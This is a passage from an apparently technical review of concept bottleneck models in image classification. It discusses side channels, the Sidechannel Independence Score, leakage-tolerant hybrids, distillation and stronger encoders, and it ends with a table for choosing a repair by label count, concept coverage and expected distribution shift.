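Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a simple measure. They replace the side channel's value with one that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training set, and count how often the prediction stays the same. They call this share the Sidechannel Independence Score. (For a score of 60% on 1,000 test images, they give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they use actually gives about 56% to 64%.)

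Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient and the head was flexible enough to use them. A penalty for disagreement between the two predictions makes the trade-off adjustable. In a linear model that predicts whether the person in a CelebA photo is young, the penalty moved most of the weight from unnamed activations to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

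The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability was much worse when the head had the wrong form. In a task that adds two handwritten digits, the digits determine the answer, but a linear head can't compute it from yes-or-no digit concepts. Models with such heads were accurate only when they relied on the side channel, which made them less interpretable. A side channel can hide a bad head by passing on ready-made combinations of concepts, such as "red but not round", so it is worth checking the head before adding a side channel.

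A high score on familiar data doesn't guarantee that the model will hold up under shift. In the example with ears and setting, switching off the unpenalised residual leaves 81% of predictions unchanged on the training data but only 19% on the test data. The score is more informative when computed on images from new contexts, and the images don't need labels.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that side channels are often necessary, because real concept sets are rarely complete, and that suitable training makes them benign. The training penalizes wrong labels when all the concepts have their true values. On CUB with 22 concepts, a hybrid with 500 unnamed activations reached 73.3% accuracy with this penalty, compared with 47.6% for a CBM without leakage. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest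 weights, compared with 4.5 for two CBMs trained from different random seeds and 2.0 for the CBM and a hybrid trained without the penalty.

This is good evidence that a hybrid can use its concepts sensibly on familiar data, but it doesn't show whether the other 500 activations contain the background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a general problem with neural networks. Shortcuts are the main concern for someone who chose a CBM because the setting will change.

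### Repairs without a side channel

Tapli and colleagues propose ways to improve a CBM while keeping all its information in the concept scores. One is distillation, which trains the head on both the class labels and the outputs of a linear probe. On ImageNet100 this raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, about a third of the way to the probe's 91.3%. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, it raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, about an eighth of the way to the probe's 47.3%. Distillation can't supply missing concepts, and if the probe relies on the setting, distillation will train the head to favour concepts that vary with the setting.

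They also put a non-linear layer between the embedding and the concept scores, so that the model no longer reduces to a linear probe. With irrelevant concepts, its accuracy on ImageNet100 then dropped by roughly 25 points, while that of a linear CBM hardly changed. This makes accuracy a better guide to the quality of the concepts, but the head is still linear, so it can't compute XOR even from correct concept scores.

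A stronger image encoder improved accuracy more than distillation did. Replacing a ResNet with a newer model called Perception Encoder raised one CBM's accuracy on ImageNet100 from 90.1% to 96.1%. It also raised the linear probe's accuracy from 91.3% to 96.6%, so the gap between the two only narrowed from 1.2 points to 0.5.

### Choosing a repair

The choice depends partly on ε. With plenty of labels from a similar task, one can estimate ε by dividing the difference in squared error between the CBM and the embedding classifier by the variance of the labels. Without labels, one can substitute the zero-shot weights for the target and calculate the share of their squared length that lies outside the concept span. This second estimate is rough because the zero-shot weights only approximate the target.

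In the table, "few" labels means around 100 and "many" means several thousand, for a 512-dimensional embedding. With 50 concepts, the threshold for a high ε is between 0.45 and 0.69 when labels are few, depending on how well one can tune the ridge penalty. When labels are many, even 0.2 is high.

| Labels | ε | Expected shift | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Low | None, or new contexts | Small CBM with a ridge penalty | It has few weights to learn, and its concepts can leave out the context. |
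| Few | High | None | Probe that starts from zero-shot weights | The concepts miss too much, and the class names supply knowledge that 100 labels can't. |
| Few | High | New contexts | Zero-shot classifier, while adding concepts | It doesn't learn from the biased labels. |
| Many | Any | None | Embedding classifier, or a CBM with a residual if people need to read the concepts | The labels can determine all 512 weights. |
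| Many | Low | New contexts | CBM without a side channel | A side channel would add little accuracy and could learn the context. |
| Many | High | New contexts | More concepts about the object, plus reweighting towards counterexamples | A side channel would raise accuracy on familiar data by learning whatever predicts the label there. |
| Any | Any | Noisy or blurred images | Encoder that copes with the noise, and no side channel if experts will correct concepts | The bottleneck gives no protection, and a side channel carries the noise past the corrections. |
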